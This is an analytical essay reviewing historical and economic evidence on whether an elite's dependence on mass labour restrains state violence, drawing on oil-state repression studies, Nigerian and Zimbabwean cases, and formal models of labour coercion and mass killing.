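# Does elite dependence on mass labour restrain state violence? The historical evidence

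## The claim that being needed protects people

Many writers have argued that an elite's dependence on the people it rules limits what it will do to them. An elite here means the people who control the state or the main productive property and who can order or stop violence. It lives on what other people produce and loses that output if it kills or cripples them, so it has a reason to hold back. That reason disappears if the elite stops needing them.

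The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, came to this conclusion by studying China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. He asked why people preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily every year to roving bandits who robbed them once and left. Unlike a roving bandit, a bandit who settles down has a stake in next year's harvest, so he takes only part of each harvest and keeps other thieves out. He also has an incentive "to prohibit the murder or maiming of his subjects", because they all pay him tax.

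The sociologist Erik Olin Wright makes a similar argument from the left in *A Framework of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*. He distinguishes exploitation, in which one group gains by appropriating another's labour effort, from nonexploitative economic oppression, in which one group gains by excluding another from a resource such as land and has no use for the excluded people's work. Exploiters need the people they exploit, and Wright thinks this constrains them. He contrasts South Africa, where white settlers relied on African workers, with North America, where settlers did not rely on Native Americans and could answer their resistance with genocide. The comparison is a weak test because the two places differ in so many other ways, but it does illustrate what the claim predicts.

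The question has become pressing because several writers on artificial intelligence now apply the claim to automation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy rests on the economy's need for the population. *The Intelligence Curse* compares an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams* (2026) extends the argument to mass armies, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends it to the people whose support anyone planning a coup currently has to win.

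### Work, taxes and armed service

Labour dependence is how much an elite's income or power would fall if a given population stopped working for it. This definition covers three relationships that often occur separately.

An elite may depend directly on people's work, as a plantation or mine owner does. If the workers stop, income stops within days.

A government may depend on people's labour through taxes, without ever supervising their work. *A political economy of human rights*, a cross-national study of oil and gas revenue, starts from this dependence. Repression means state violence or legal restriction against people within the territory, to prevent or punish opposition. It reduces the revenue of a government that lives on taxes, since people in prison or in hiding earn little that anyone can tax. The government of a rentier state loses less, because it lives mainly on rents (income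 from owning a scarce resource, beyond the cost of extracting it) and taxes its citizens little. The study argues that such governments are more likely to use indiscriminate violence.

An elite may also depend on people as soldiers, police and informers. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have superior force because they outnumber their rulers. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt making the same point about modern tyranny. She wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and a network of informers, and that only robot soldiers could free him from that need.

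Hume's emperor had to keep his guards content, but he could use them against everyone else, so a ruler's need for armed men may do little to protect the rest of the population. A ruler can recruit his police from one region or ethnic group and send them against another. Armed service protects a whole population only when the ruler needs most of it under arms, as in the era of mass conscript armies. Von Knebel collects research suggesting that European governments widened the vote around major wars because they needed willing recruits and higher taxes. That evidence concerns voting rights, however, and a government can give its recruits the vote while treating people outside the electorate brutally. Much of the literature on elites and dependence also measures democracy, so readers can only infer its implications for violence.

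The claim means little unless it specifies who needs whom, and for what. An oil-rich ruler, for example, may not need to tax anyone but still need soldiers. A slaveholding elite needs the labour of people it would be afraid to arm.

### Lost output, strikes and escape

Dependence on workers could restrain an elite's violence even if the workers do nothing, because killing them reduces the elite's income. The strength of this restraint depends on the ruler's share of what the workers produce. Olson calls a ruler's stake in the total income of his territory an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third of any extra income in taxes also bears a third of any loss. An officer who orders a massacre may bear none of the loss if the harvest belonged to a landlord. The restraint also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects a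 short reign does better to seize assets than to tax them, and the same reasoning extends to lives. A ruler who expects to fall next year loses little by killing people whose taxes would have gone to his successor.

Workers can also withhold their effort. Wright stresses that people, unlike machines, always keep some control over how hard they work, so an exploiter has to pay for supervision, surveillance and sanctions. Workers have a form of power because they can impose these costs. Under the lost-output argument, even a perfectly passive workforce would be protected, whereas a strike requires workers to act together, and the elite must then either give way or shoot. The elite's need for labour makes a strike effective, but it also makes the elite more anxious to break it.

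The remaining protection is that workers can leave. Economists call the best life a worker could have by leaving her employer, owner or territory her outside option. Where workers have good outside options, a brutal employer loses his workforce to a milder one. This protects workers only while they are able to leave, and an elite that needs them has a strong reason to prevent it. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler) models plantation owners who lobby government to evict and jail smallholders to make life off the plantation worse.

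### Need as a reason for violence

That last possibility leads to the opposite claim, that dependence causes violence. People often do not want to do the work elites need for the pay elites want to offer, so someone must force them to start and stop them from leaving. Labour coercion, meaning the use or threat of force to make people work, or to make them accept worse terms than they otherwise would, has been the normal condition of labour for much of recorded history. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, worked out when employers will use more of it.

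In their model an employer chooses a quantity of "guns", *g*, which stands for all his coercive tools: armed guards, confiscated identity papers, a friendly court, strikebreakers. A worker who refuses the job gets her outside option, worth *u*, but suffers *g* on the way out. Refusing is therefore worth *u* − *g*. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work, and *a* is the probability that the work succeeds, which rises with her effort. The employer pays a wage after success and punishes failure. If effort costs the worker *c*(*a*), and *c*′(*a*) is the cost of a little more of it, the cheapest wage that both keeps her and draws out effort *a* is

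*w* = *u* − *g* + *c*(*a*) + (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*).

Each extra unit of guns lowers this wage by one unit. The employer pays the wage only when the work succeeds, with probability *a*, so an extra unit of guns saves him *a* on average, and he buys guns until the next one costs more than that. An employer who wants more effort will therefore use more force. When the price of his output rises, he wants more effort and coercion rises. When the worker's outside option *u* rises, effort becomes more expensive, so he settles for less of it and coercion falls. Scarce labour may raise both the price of output and the outside option, so its net effect on coercion depends on which rises more.

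The rival claim and the protective claim disagree less than they seem to. The basic version of the model assumes that punishment costs the employer nothing, so it leaves out the loss the protective claim relies on, a worker too badly hurt to produce. Olson never thought the settled bandit kind. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though a rancher also fences them in. The interest that makes a ruler protect his subjects also makes him take as much from them as he can.

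### A mine with and without replacements

An invented example shows how both claims can hold at once. A mine lies in a remote valley that no new workers can reach, and its owner also commands the local police. On tolerable hours, a miner lasts ten years and digs ore worth 100 coins a year after the cost of his food and guards, or 1,000 coins in total. If the owner drove him harder, he would bring in 150 coins a year but die after four years, for a total of 600. The owner would lose 400 coins on every miner he worked to death, so he keeps the hours tolerable.

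He still uses force, because the miners would rather farm the hillside and without guards he would have to pay each man 50 coins a year to stay. Guards cost him 10 coins a year per miner, so he saves 40 on each by locking the miners in at night and flogging runaways. Because he needs the men, he keeps them alive but also holds them captive.

Then a road opens, and a trader offers captives at 100 coins each. After the purchase price, a miner on tolerable hours earns the owner 900 coins over ten years, or 90 a year. A miner worked to death earns 500 over four years, or 125 a year. Working miners to death is now more profitable, and remains so until a replacement costs more than about 333 coins. The owner needs miners as much as before, but their replaceability has increased. Replaceability is how cheaply an elite can substitute new workers for those who die, flee or refuse. Need for a workforce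 protects individual workers only when new ones are hard to get.

The replacements can be unemployed workers as well as captives. Karl Marx called the unemployed an industrial reserve army, and Peschanski, in *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory*, uses the idea to argue that people who look superfluous to exploiters still affect how exploitation works. If hungry men were queuing at the gate for work, the owner could dismiss his guards, because the threat of hunger would keep the miners from leaving.

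Finally, suppose a machine digs the ore. The owner then has no reason to lock the miners in and no financial reason to keep them alive. Whether he harms them depends on whether they live on land he wants and whether he fears or hates them. The end of dependence removes a restraint, but killing still requires a motive, such as the desire for land among Wright's North American settlers.

### Which violence, and against whom

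State violence covers killing, torture, imprisonment, forced labour, expulsion and deliberate starvation that a state carries out or knowingly permits. An elite that needs workers has different reasons to avoid or use each of these.

| Form of violence | Labour the elite loses | What the elite may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing (the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless civilians), deliberate starvation | All the future work of the dead | Land, property, the end of a feared group |
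| Expulsion | All the future work of those who leave | Land, property |
| Killing a few people as an example | Very little | Obedience from the rest |
| Imprisonment | The prisoners' work, unless they work in prison | Removal of organisers, sometimes cheap convict labour |
| Torture and flogging | Days of work, sometimes a worker's health | Obedience, information |
| Forced labour | None, while the workers survive | The work itself, at little or no wage |

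The protective claim is strongest in the top two rows. It barely applies to a strike leader, because killing him loses the elite only one man's output and may frighten a thousand others back to work. In the bottom row the rival claim applies instead, since an elite that needs nobody's labour has no reason to force people to work. A population whose labour is needed can therefore be quite safe from extermination and still live under constant violence. Within a population, lost output gives an elite a reason to spare a healthy adult, a weaker reason to feed a child who will work in ten years, and no reason to feed someone too old or ill to work.

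### What would count as evidence

If elites' need for labour restrains state violence, we should find more in the historical record than a general association between useful people and gentle rulers. Five questions help to distinguish this claim from its rival and from explanations that don't involve labour.

- Does violence change after need changes, in the same place and under the same rulers? Killing that rises when a crop fails or an industry closes supports the protective claim. Floggings or arrests that rise when the price of the crop rises support the rival. Where an event hits some districts and spares others, researchers can compare the change in each group, a method they call difference-in-differences.
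- Do replaceability and outside options matter as the mine suggests? Treatment should become deadlier when new workers become cheap, and coercion should ease when workers gain somewhere to go, unless the elite blocks the way.
- Do people who can work fare better than their relatives who cannot?
- What reasons did the perpetrators give? Minutes and orders that cite a labour shortage as grounds for sparing people carry more weight than a pattern in the statistics, although officials also use economic language to defend decisions they made for other reasons.
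- Did the elite kill people whose work it knew it needed? Such cases count heavily against the protective claim, or at least show what can override it. Long periods in which rulers left people alone without needing them would show that other restraints exist.

Governments with oil need their citizens' taxes less, but checking whether they repress more is not a simple test, because countries do not receive oil income at random. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, object that reliance on resources is itself an outcome of a country's politics and economy, and that lasting differences between countries may produce the apparent effect on democracy. Andersen and Ross, in reply, summarise the challenge as reverse causality and omitted variables. Both problems also apply to repression. A government that terrorises its merchants and farmers may ruin every industry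 except oil, so that its reliance on oil results from the repression. Weissbrodt and Finnegan (2019), in *Human Rights Conditions*, review research on causes of rights violations, including civil war, weak courts and corruption, any of which may accompany oil for reasons unrelated to taxation.

Even a correlation that survived these objections would not isolate labour dependence. Oil revenue both lowers a ruler's need for taxes and pays for more police, and the two effects would look alike in the data. Foreign buyers may also matter. Bader and Daxecker (2015) argue in *A Chinese Resource Curse* that dependence on oil exports to the United States harms human rights more than dependence on exports to China. If only the need for citizens' taxes mattered, the buyer's identity should make no difference.

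## Oil states and repression

Oil can free a government from needing most of its people. A small workforce, often partly foreign, can pump enough oil for export to fund ministries, an army and a royal court. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, trace the modern idea of the rentier state to a 1970 study by the economist Hossein Mahdavy, who wrote mainly about Iran. Little else appeared until Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a volume on the subject in 1987. Vlaskamp, in *Pathways to instability*, uses a definition from this literature in which a small part of society creates a rentier economy's wealth and everybody else only distributes or spends it.

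The argument is that a government that wants people's taxes has to win some cooperation, usually by providing services and keeping its bargains, because people can hide their income, work less or refuse to pay if they think their neighbours pay nothing. Oil revenue requires no such cooperation. A government with enough of it can keep taxes low, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to ask where the money goes. It can also hand out jobs and subsidies, which makes citizens dependent on a government that needs very little from them. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued more generally that the source of a state's revenue shapes all its political institutions.

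Michael Ross turned these ideas into separate hypotheses in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, a 2001 study of 113 states. Under his "rentier effect", low taxes and patronage weaken the demand for democracy. Under the "repression effect", oil money pays for stronger security forces, which put down whatever demand remains. Under the slower "modernization effect", growth based on oil does not bring the social changes, such as more schooling and more specialised jobs, that tend to produce democratic government. Ross found at least limited support for all three.

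These effects have different implications for violence. Rulers who buy consent may seldom need to use force, but spending the same money on police prepares them to use it. The modernization effect is closest to labour dependence, because people with specialised skills are harder to replace and can bargain with an elite that needs them.

### Oil revenue and physical abuse

Ross's repression effect concerns what oil money can buy, whereas Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young, in *A political economy of human rights*, looked at the revenue a government loses through repression. It loses the taxes of the people it kills or jails, and citizens who see their neighbours disappear become less willing to pay what they owe. Oil income cushions both losses, so DeMeritt and Young expected oil states to repress more, whether or not they were democracies.

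They tested this on 141 states between 1977 and 1999. Their main measure was an index of how often a government commits extrajudicial killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, which they reversed to run from 0 for the least abuse to 8 for the most. They also checked their results against two versions of a five-point political terror scale, one based on Amnesty International's reports and the other on the US State Department's.

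They measured oil in two ways. One variable marks countries that earned more than a third of their export revenue from fuel. The other is fuel rent per head, a country's oil and gas rents divided by its population.

The scores are ranked categories, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 6 to 7. DeMeritt and Young therefore used ordered logit, which estimates the probability of each score. They controlled for the previous year's score, so their estimates show how much abuse oil adds to what a country's recent record would predict. They also controlled for democracy, income, population, war, violent dissent, mountainous terrain and the leader's job security. Both oil measures predicted more repression on all three scales. The table shows the change in the probability of each score on the main index, in percentage points, with the other variables held at typical values.

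| Abuse score | Oil exporter compared with non-exporter | Highest fuel rent per head compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least) | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| 2 | −5.8 | −20.6 |
| 3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| 4 | +6.2 | no clear change |
| 5 | +2.8 | +17.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| 7 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| 8 (most) | +0.1 | +3.7 |

Exporting oil mostly moves countries from low scores to middling ones. It raises the chance of scoring 4 or more by about ten percentage points, six of which come from scores of exactly 4. The figures for rents are larger partly because they compare the two extremes in the data, and hardly any country moves from one to the other. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers avoid the worst abuse because it provokes revolt later, a risk that oil does not remove. The index also cannot single out mass killing, because frequent killing gets the same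 score whether it has hundreds of victims or hundreds of thousands.

The finding for exporters is more robust than the finding for rents. When DeMeritt and Young added a marker for North Africa and the Middle East, exporters still did worse on all three scales, but rents kept a statistically significant effect on only one. Rents also lost significance in a model that gave each level of democracy its own effect. Exporters did worse on each of the four abuses taken separately, while higher rents predicted more killing and torture but had no clear effect on disappearances or political imprisonment. This fits poorly with an argument about lost taxpayers, because prisoners stop paying tax too.

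None of this measures labour dependence. Both oil variables are proxies for a government's reduced need for its citizens' money, and the first, a share of exports, is a rough guide to the state budget. A government can fund itself from oil while landowners in the same country need thousands of farm workers and have some say over whom the army shoots. The estimates also do not separate Ross's repression effect from the lower cost of losing taxpayers. DeMeritt and Young mostly compare countries with one another, so they cannot rule out that something else causes both oil reliance and brutality.

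### The dispute over oil and democracy

Researchers have debated that last problem mainly in the study of democracy, where it bears on the resource curse, the contested finding that resource wealth makes countries less democratic, poorer or more violent. Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid the problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They plotted resource income against democracy for 53 resource-reliant countries. In eight, democracy was lower when resource income was higher, as the curse would predict. In 19, the two rose and fell together, and Haber and Menaldo saw no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

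Andersen and Ross used the same data to reply that this method has no control group. The oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster. They counted any country with more than $100 of oil income per head as a producer. Between 1940 and 1980 the yearly chance of a transition to democracy was about 1.7 per cent for producers and non-producers alike. Between 1981 and 2002 it was 3.7 per cent for non-producers, 1.6 per cent for producers, and 0.7 per cent for countries with more than $500 of oil income per head.

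They also doubted that the earlier years offered much evidence. No country passed the $100 mark before 1918, and only four had done so by 1949. Until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated contracts and seized company assets, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross think this shift explains the timing of the curse, though they concede that they cannot prove it without better data on nationalisation. If they are right, the ruler's income mattered more than the industry's need for workers. Oilfields employed few people both before and after the takeovers, so a change in labour needs is an unlikely cause.

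The estimated effect depends heavily on the year the oil curse is assumed to begin. If it begins in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it begins in 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points.

Later researchers have found that oil affects politics in some settings but not in others. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil rents on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, used data on more than 3,800 major oil fields and found that oil harms democracy where it is cheap to produce, but that the harm fades where it is costly. That fits the rentier argument, since costly oil yields little rent. Because governments choose how much to drill, Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects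 of Oil Wealth on Development*, estimated oil's effects from the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form. He found that oil impedes democracy and weakens a state's ability to tax, but found no evidence that it increases civil conflict, coup attempts or political purges.

Two recent studies compare areas within countries rather than whole countries. In Brazil, a 1997 law shares out offshore oil royalties by a formula based on geography, oil prices and population, which mayors cannot change. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, compared about 950 municipalities and found that royalties helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where courts, auditors and councils were weak. Those incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. Duodu (2025), in *Where Do Oil Windfalls Reach?*, compared areas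 with and without petroleum inside the same countries between 1989 and 2014. He found that petroleum areas grew about eight per cent brighter at night during the boom of 1998 to 2008, with no systematic rise in organised conflict overall.

The Brazilian evidence is the cleanest, and it supports Ross's patronage mechanism. But it concerns votes in a democracy, and rulers who can win elections by handing out jobs have less reason to use force. Neither study measures the killing, torture or imprisonment that DeMeritt and Young tried to explain.

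### State violence when oil begins or runs down

Tracking repression within a country as its oil income changes is a better test of whether need restrains elites. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil output peaked until twenty years after. Government revenue began to shrink a year after the peak, and ten years on it had fallen by about 10 per cent of national income. Democracy scores had been flat beforehand, then rose by about nine points out of 100 over fifteen years, relative to the trend among all 36 countries.

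Andersen and colleagues found no change in killings and torture by government agents for most of the first decade after the peak, even though pro-democracy protests were increasing. The violence fell sharply only after about ten years, when elections had become much more competitive. If rulers had been limiting violence to protect tax revenue, it should have fallen once oil income started to shrink. The delay suggests that governments became less violent because voters and rivals could constrain them. Renewed need for taxpayers may have helped to make elections more competitive, but it did not directly reduce the violence.

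*Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression* reports that governments expecting new oil wealth step up repression between the discovery and the first income from it. This also complicates the case, because those governments still need taxes and would lose as much revenue as before by losing taxpayers. The paper's explanation is that rebels see a last chance to strike before the government grows rich, and the government tries to crush them first.

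### Why many oil monarchies buy consent

DeMeritt and Young acknowledge that rulers with little need for taxpayers may still treat their citizens gently. They contrast Saudi Arabia, which distributed oil income to its people, with China, which relied on its citizens for revenue and still chose repression in 1989. They suspect that population explains part of the difference. A ruler with $10 billion a year to give away could give one million citizens $10,000 each, but a hundred million citizens only $100 each, which buys little loyalty. Where oil is plentiful and citizens are few, a ruler is better off paying people than risking the revolts that violence may bring.

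Oil rulers commonly spend on both welfare and police. Vlaskamp describes how they use free public services and a decent standard of living to win acceptance, and security forces to deter anyone they fail to win over. Welfare spending did not bring political rights in Saudi Arabia, whose democracy score in the late 1970s was the lowest that Andersen, Hamang and Ross recorded for any of their 36 countries. Rulers who pay their citizens still need security forces, and Bahrain has recruited some of its own abroad.

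Vlaskamp studied how 29 oil-rich countries fared in the 1980s, when the price of a barrel fell from almost $37 to below $20. Every country that became unstable had low oil wealth per head and relied heavily on oil exports. Each also had extensive political favours, generous public services, or enough political freedom for people to protest. Countries with a great deal of oil per head remained stable. People's security in oil states therefore depended on the size of the state's oil income and the ruler's fear of unrest.

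The Gulf monarchies also treat the workers they need worse than the citizens whose labour they can largely do without. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, often under rules that have tied their right to stay to a single employer, and they risk deportation if they strike. Citizens receive subsidised services and secure government jobs. Citizenship and the ruler's wish for a loyal population protect people there better than the state's need for their labour does. The migrants' position matches the prediction that elites control the workers they need, and migrants are easier to control because the state can send them home and replace them.

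### Institutions that came before oil

Norway is the standard example of a country that became rich in oil and stayed democratic. According to Karl, as summarised by Bhavnani and colleagues, Norway already had a capable state when it found oil, and its officials had routine ways to settle disputes, compare policies and limit the scramble for oil money. The country was also already wealthy, and its government "felt no strong need for a qualitatively new revenue base". Norwegians already had the means to control their government, and the oil money did not take those means away.

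The well-known case of Norway is limited evidence on whether a state's need for its citizens restrains repression. It is a single case, and Bhavnani and colleagues point out that it differs from Iran or Venezuela in many other ways. It also depended only modestly on oil, which by Vlaskamp's figures averaged slightly under 5 per cent of the economy in the early 1980s, compared with around 70 per cent in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. A Norwegian government that stopped taxing its citizens would have run out of money, so Norway shows that a state can add oil income to taxes without harm, but not what a state would do if it no longer needed taxes.

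Guyana, a newer producer, is a harder test because its politics were already divided along ethnic lines when oil arrived. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find little evidence that oil has made a coup or civil war more likely there. They argue that the threats to Guyanese democracy come from winner-take-all elections and politicians' weak commitment to democratic rules.

### The Niger Delta and Marange

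National averages don't show what happens around individual wells and mines, where a government may want the resource but regard the local people as an obstacle. Nigeria and Zimbabwe both faced trouble in such areas in the late 2000s, but ended up treating the local people very differently.

Nigeria's oil comes largely from the Niger Delta. Around 2006 armed groups there, angry that the region saw little of the benefit, began to attack pipelines and kidnap oil workers. Walls and During (2020), in *The Presidential Amnesty Programme of 2009 and Nigerian Oil Production*, put the lost output between 2006 and 2009 at more than 650,000 barrels a day. Kujenga Amani's *Post-Amnesty Reintegration and Peacebuilding Challenges in Nigeria's Niger Delta Region* (2014) gives a much bigger loss, with output as low as 700,000 barrels a day before it recovered to at least 2.4 million. The government first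 tried a military campaign, then in June 2009 offered an amnesty, with a pardon, training and a monthly stipend for fighters who gave up their weapons.

The United States Institute of Peace counted 20,192 registered former militants on stipends of $430 a month, or about $104 million a year. The 650,000 barrels lost each day were worth $39 million at $60 a barrel, roughly the price in 2009. A year of stipends therefore cost less than three days of lost oil, though the government had to share the oil income with companies. The government had no use for the militants' labour and paid them because they could stop production.

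The peace has been expensive and incomplete. The government planned to reintegrate the fighters within five years, but AAPW (2021) found that they were still living on the stipends more than a decade later. A new armed group, the Niger Delta Avengers, appeared in 2016.

Villagers discovered diamonds in the Marange district of eastern Zimbabwe in June 2006. The government at first encouraged anyone to dig, then sent in police that November to drive out unlicensed miners. Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* records police orders to shoot miners on sight and a local prison holding 1,300 people more than its capacity. Even so, more than 35,000 people were mining or buying diamonds there by October 2008. On 27 October the army launched an operation to take the fields, and for three weeks soldiers fired on miners at work and on people in their villages, killing more than 200. Between 1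 and 12 November, the morgue in the nearby city of Mutare received 107 bodies from Marange.

After clearing the fields, the soldiers needed people to dig, so they forced villagers, including children, into mining syndicates under the soldiers' control. Human Rights Watch interviewed children who had carried ore for up to eleven hours a day without pay. It also interviewed a miner whose syndicate tried to leave after soldiers cheated it. The soldiers shot at the men, killing one and maiming another. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, killings had decreased but the army still held most of the fields. The army may have killed fewer people because it now needed workers, or because it had already driven off its rivals.

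The ruling party needed its soldiers above all. Inflation had destroyed the value of their pay, and the party had just lost an election and agreed to share power. Commanders rotated brigades through Marange so that each could profit from the diamonds. Like Hume's emperor, the party kept its armed men content at everyone else's expense. Individual diggers had little protection, because unemployment stood at about 80 per cent and the army could easily replace them.

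Saroka (2020), in *The Moderating Effects of the Need for Multinational Investment on State Repression*, attributes the contrast to Nigeria's need for foreign companies. Nigeria depended on them to extract its oil, and they avoid places where soldiers or rebels endanger their staff and equipment. Zimbabwe could mine diamonds by hand and had excluded foreign firms from the field.

Saroka tested the idea on a grid that divides the world's land into squares about 55 kilometres across, using data from 1990 to 2009. The odds that a government killed or attacked civilians in a given square and year were about 2.2 times as high where the square contained easily mined diamonds. Oil deposits made no statistically significant difference. These results support his claim that diamonds increase the danger to civilians, but they are weak evidence that investors restrain governments around oil. Mining these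 diamonds also takes many more workers than producing oil, so an elite that depended on local labour for its income was, if anything, more likely to attack the people who lived there.

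## Mass killing since 1945

Some governments have gone much further than Zimbabwe's at Marange and tried to destroy whole populations. Scholars call such a campaign genocide if it aims to destroy an ethnic, national or religious group, and politicide if it targets people for their politics. In *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, Anderton and Brauer (2019) conservatively estimate that mass atrocities have killed about 100 million people since 1900. According to Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, about 93 per cent of the mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 occurred during wars within states.

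A government that kills the losers of such a war gives up decades of possible tax revenue. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model when a ruler would still gain from the killing. They expect it mainly in countries with large resource rents, unproductive labour, a population polarised between large rival groups, and institutions that restrict how the ruler divides the rents. The prediction about unproductive labour is a mathematical version of the claim that dependence on labour restrains state violence.

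### The price of peace and the value of labour

Their model country has *N* people in two groups, and the ruling group has *N*ⱼ members. Each worker produces *β* a year. The country also earns a resource rent *R*, which stays the same however many people are alive. The ruler can share this income with the weaker group or kill its members. The weaker group can revolt, and its chance of winning equals its share of the population. A war costs *d*. Income of 1 next year is worth *δ* today, where *δ* is below 1.

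Killing gives the ruling group a larger share of every future year's rent, because nobody remains to claim the rest. It also loses everything the victims would have produced. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's condition for violence is

*R* > (*d* − *βN*)(1 − *δ*) + *δβN*ⱼ.

One way to reach this condition is to compare two sums. The first is the lost output. If the ruler kills the weaker group's *N*ᵢ members at the end of a year, he loses the *βN*ᵢ they would have produced in each later year, which is worth *δβN*ᵢ/(1 − *δ*) today. The second sum is the price of peace. To prevent a revolt, the ruler must offer the weaker group as much as it could expect to gain by fighting. If it won, it would take that year's whole income less the cost of the war, kill the old rulers in its turn, and keep the rent and its own output from then on. Its chance of winning is *N*ᵢ/*N*, so the price of peace is

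(*N*ᵢ/*N*) × [*R* + *βN* − *d* + *δ*(*R* + *βN*ᵢ)/(1 − *δ*)].

The ruler gains by killing when this price exceeds the lost output, and rearranging that comparison gives the condition.

Suppose the country has 100 people, 60 of them in the ruling group. A war costs 50 and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, so an income of 1 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 9 today. If each worker produces 1, the ruling group gains from killing once the rent exceeds (50 − 100) × 0.1 + 0.9 × 60 = 49. If each worker produces 0.5, the threshold falls to (50 − 50) × 0.1 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.

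| Output per worker | Annual rent | Price of peace | Output lost by killing | The ruler gains more by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 324 | 360 | sharing |
| 1 | 60 | 404 | 360 | killing |
| 0.5 | 20 | 152 | 180 | sharing |
| 0.5 | 40 | 232 | 180 | killing |

With a rent of 40, the ruler shares with productive workers and kills unproductive ones. Halving workers' output reduces the amount the ruler must share to keep the peace, since the country is then a smaller prize for rebels. But this amount falls by less than output does, because rebels can still fight over the rent. People are in danger when they produce little compared with the rent, so in this example unproductive workers in a country without resources are safe. The ruler kills when the rent exceeds 49 in the richer country and 27 in the poorer one, which are similar shares of total income (33 and 35 per cent).

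A ruler with a shorter horizon has a lower threshold, as Olson's argument about short reigns would suggest. If *δ* drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold for the more productive workers drops from 49 to 5. A larger ruling group raises the threshold. A group of 90 would need a rent above 76, because ten opponents have little chance of winning and will settle for little. By this logic small minorities are the safest, which doesn't fit Nazi Germany's murder of a small Jewish minority.

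In the model, the ruler meets no resistance when he kills, nobody flees or punishes him, and he has no means of coercion short of killing. The mine owner in the earlier example could lock his workers in at night. A ruler who could do the same to a whole group would have to give up less to keep the peace, and he would lose no output. Adding this option to the model would make killing rarer and captivity more common.

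### Guarantees that raise the danger

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner found that an outsider who tries to protect the weaker group by insisting that the ruler give it a fair minimum share can make killing more attractive to him. In the first row of the table, peace costs the ruler 324 and killing costs him 360, so he shares. If a treaty entitled the weaker group to its population share of all income, it would receive 40 per cent of 140, or 56 a year, which is worth 560 today. Killing would still cost the ruler only 360, so he would kill instead of sharing.

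The treaty is dangerous in this example because it regulates how the ruler divides income but does not stop him from murdering the people he must share it with. Events in Rwanda followed a similar order. In August 1993 the government signed an agreement that gave the Tutsi-led rebels cabinet posts and 40 per cent of the troops in a merged army. The following April, extremists on the government side began exterminating the Tutsi. But the rebels had shown early in 1993 that they could threaten the capital, so fear of defeat explains the timing at least as well as the agreement does.

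In *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) apply the same caution to threats of third-party intervention, which in effect cap how many people a ruler can kill. They advise looking at a country's economic structure and social divisions before judging either caps or minimum standards.

### Oil, timber and farmland

Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data for 1960 to 2007, a period in which 28 countries had episodes of mass killing. In a 2014 draft of the article, they estimated the annual risk at 3.3 per cent for a country without oil and 5.9 per cent for one where oil came to 75 per cent of GDP. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were close to that extreme share in the early 1980s, and neither monarchy committed a mass killing. Iraq, which also depended on oil, killed tens of thousands of Kurds in 1988.

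The study also compared ethnic groups. A group was more likely to suffer mass killing if its home region produced oil or diamonds, but timber had no such effect. This contrast is the study's best evidence that dependence on labour restrains killing, because logging needs many workers and pumping oil needs few. If rulers killed simply to seize valuable resources, groups in timber-producing regions should have been at greater risk too.

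Fertile soil also raised a group's risk of mass killing, even though farming needs a great deal of labour. This is probably because the land needs farmers, but not the ones already there. A ruler can clear a district and settle his own supporters there, so its people are as replaceable as the miners were after the road opened.

Economists André and Platteau had surveyed a crowded district of north-western Rwanda shortly before the genocide, and they later traced the survivors. According to Hoeffler's summary, their survey had identified only one Tutsi, yet about 5 per cent of the local population died, including a number of Hutu. Ethnic hatred can hardly explain why Hutu killed other Hutu there. Many of the victims owned more land than their neighbours or had a reputation as troublemakers. Where land is that scarce, an extra worker adds little to the harvest compared with a dead neighbour's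 field.

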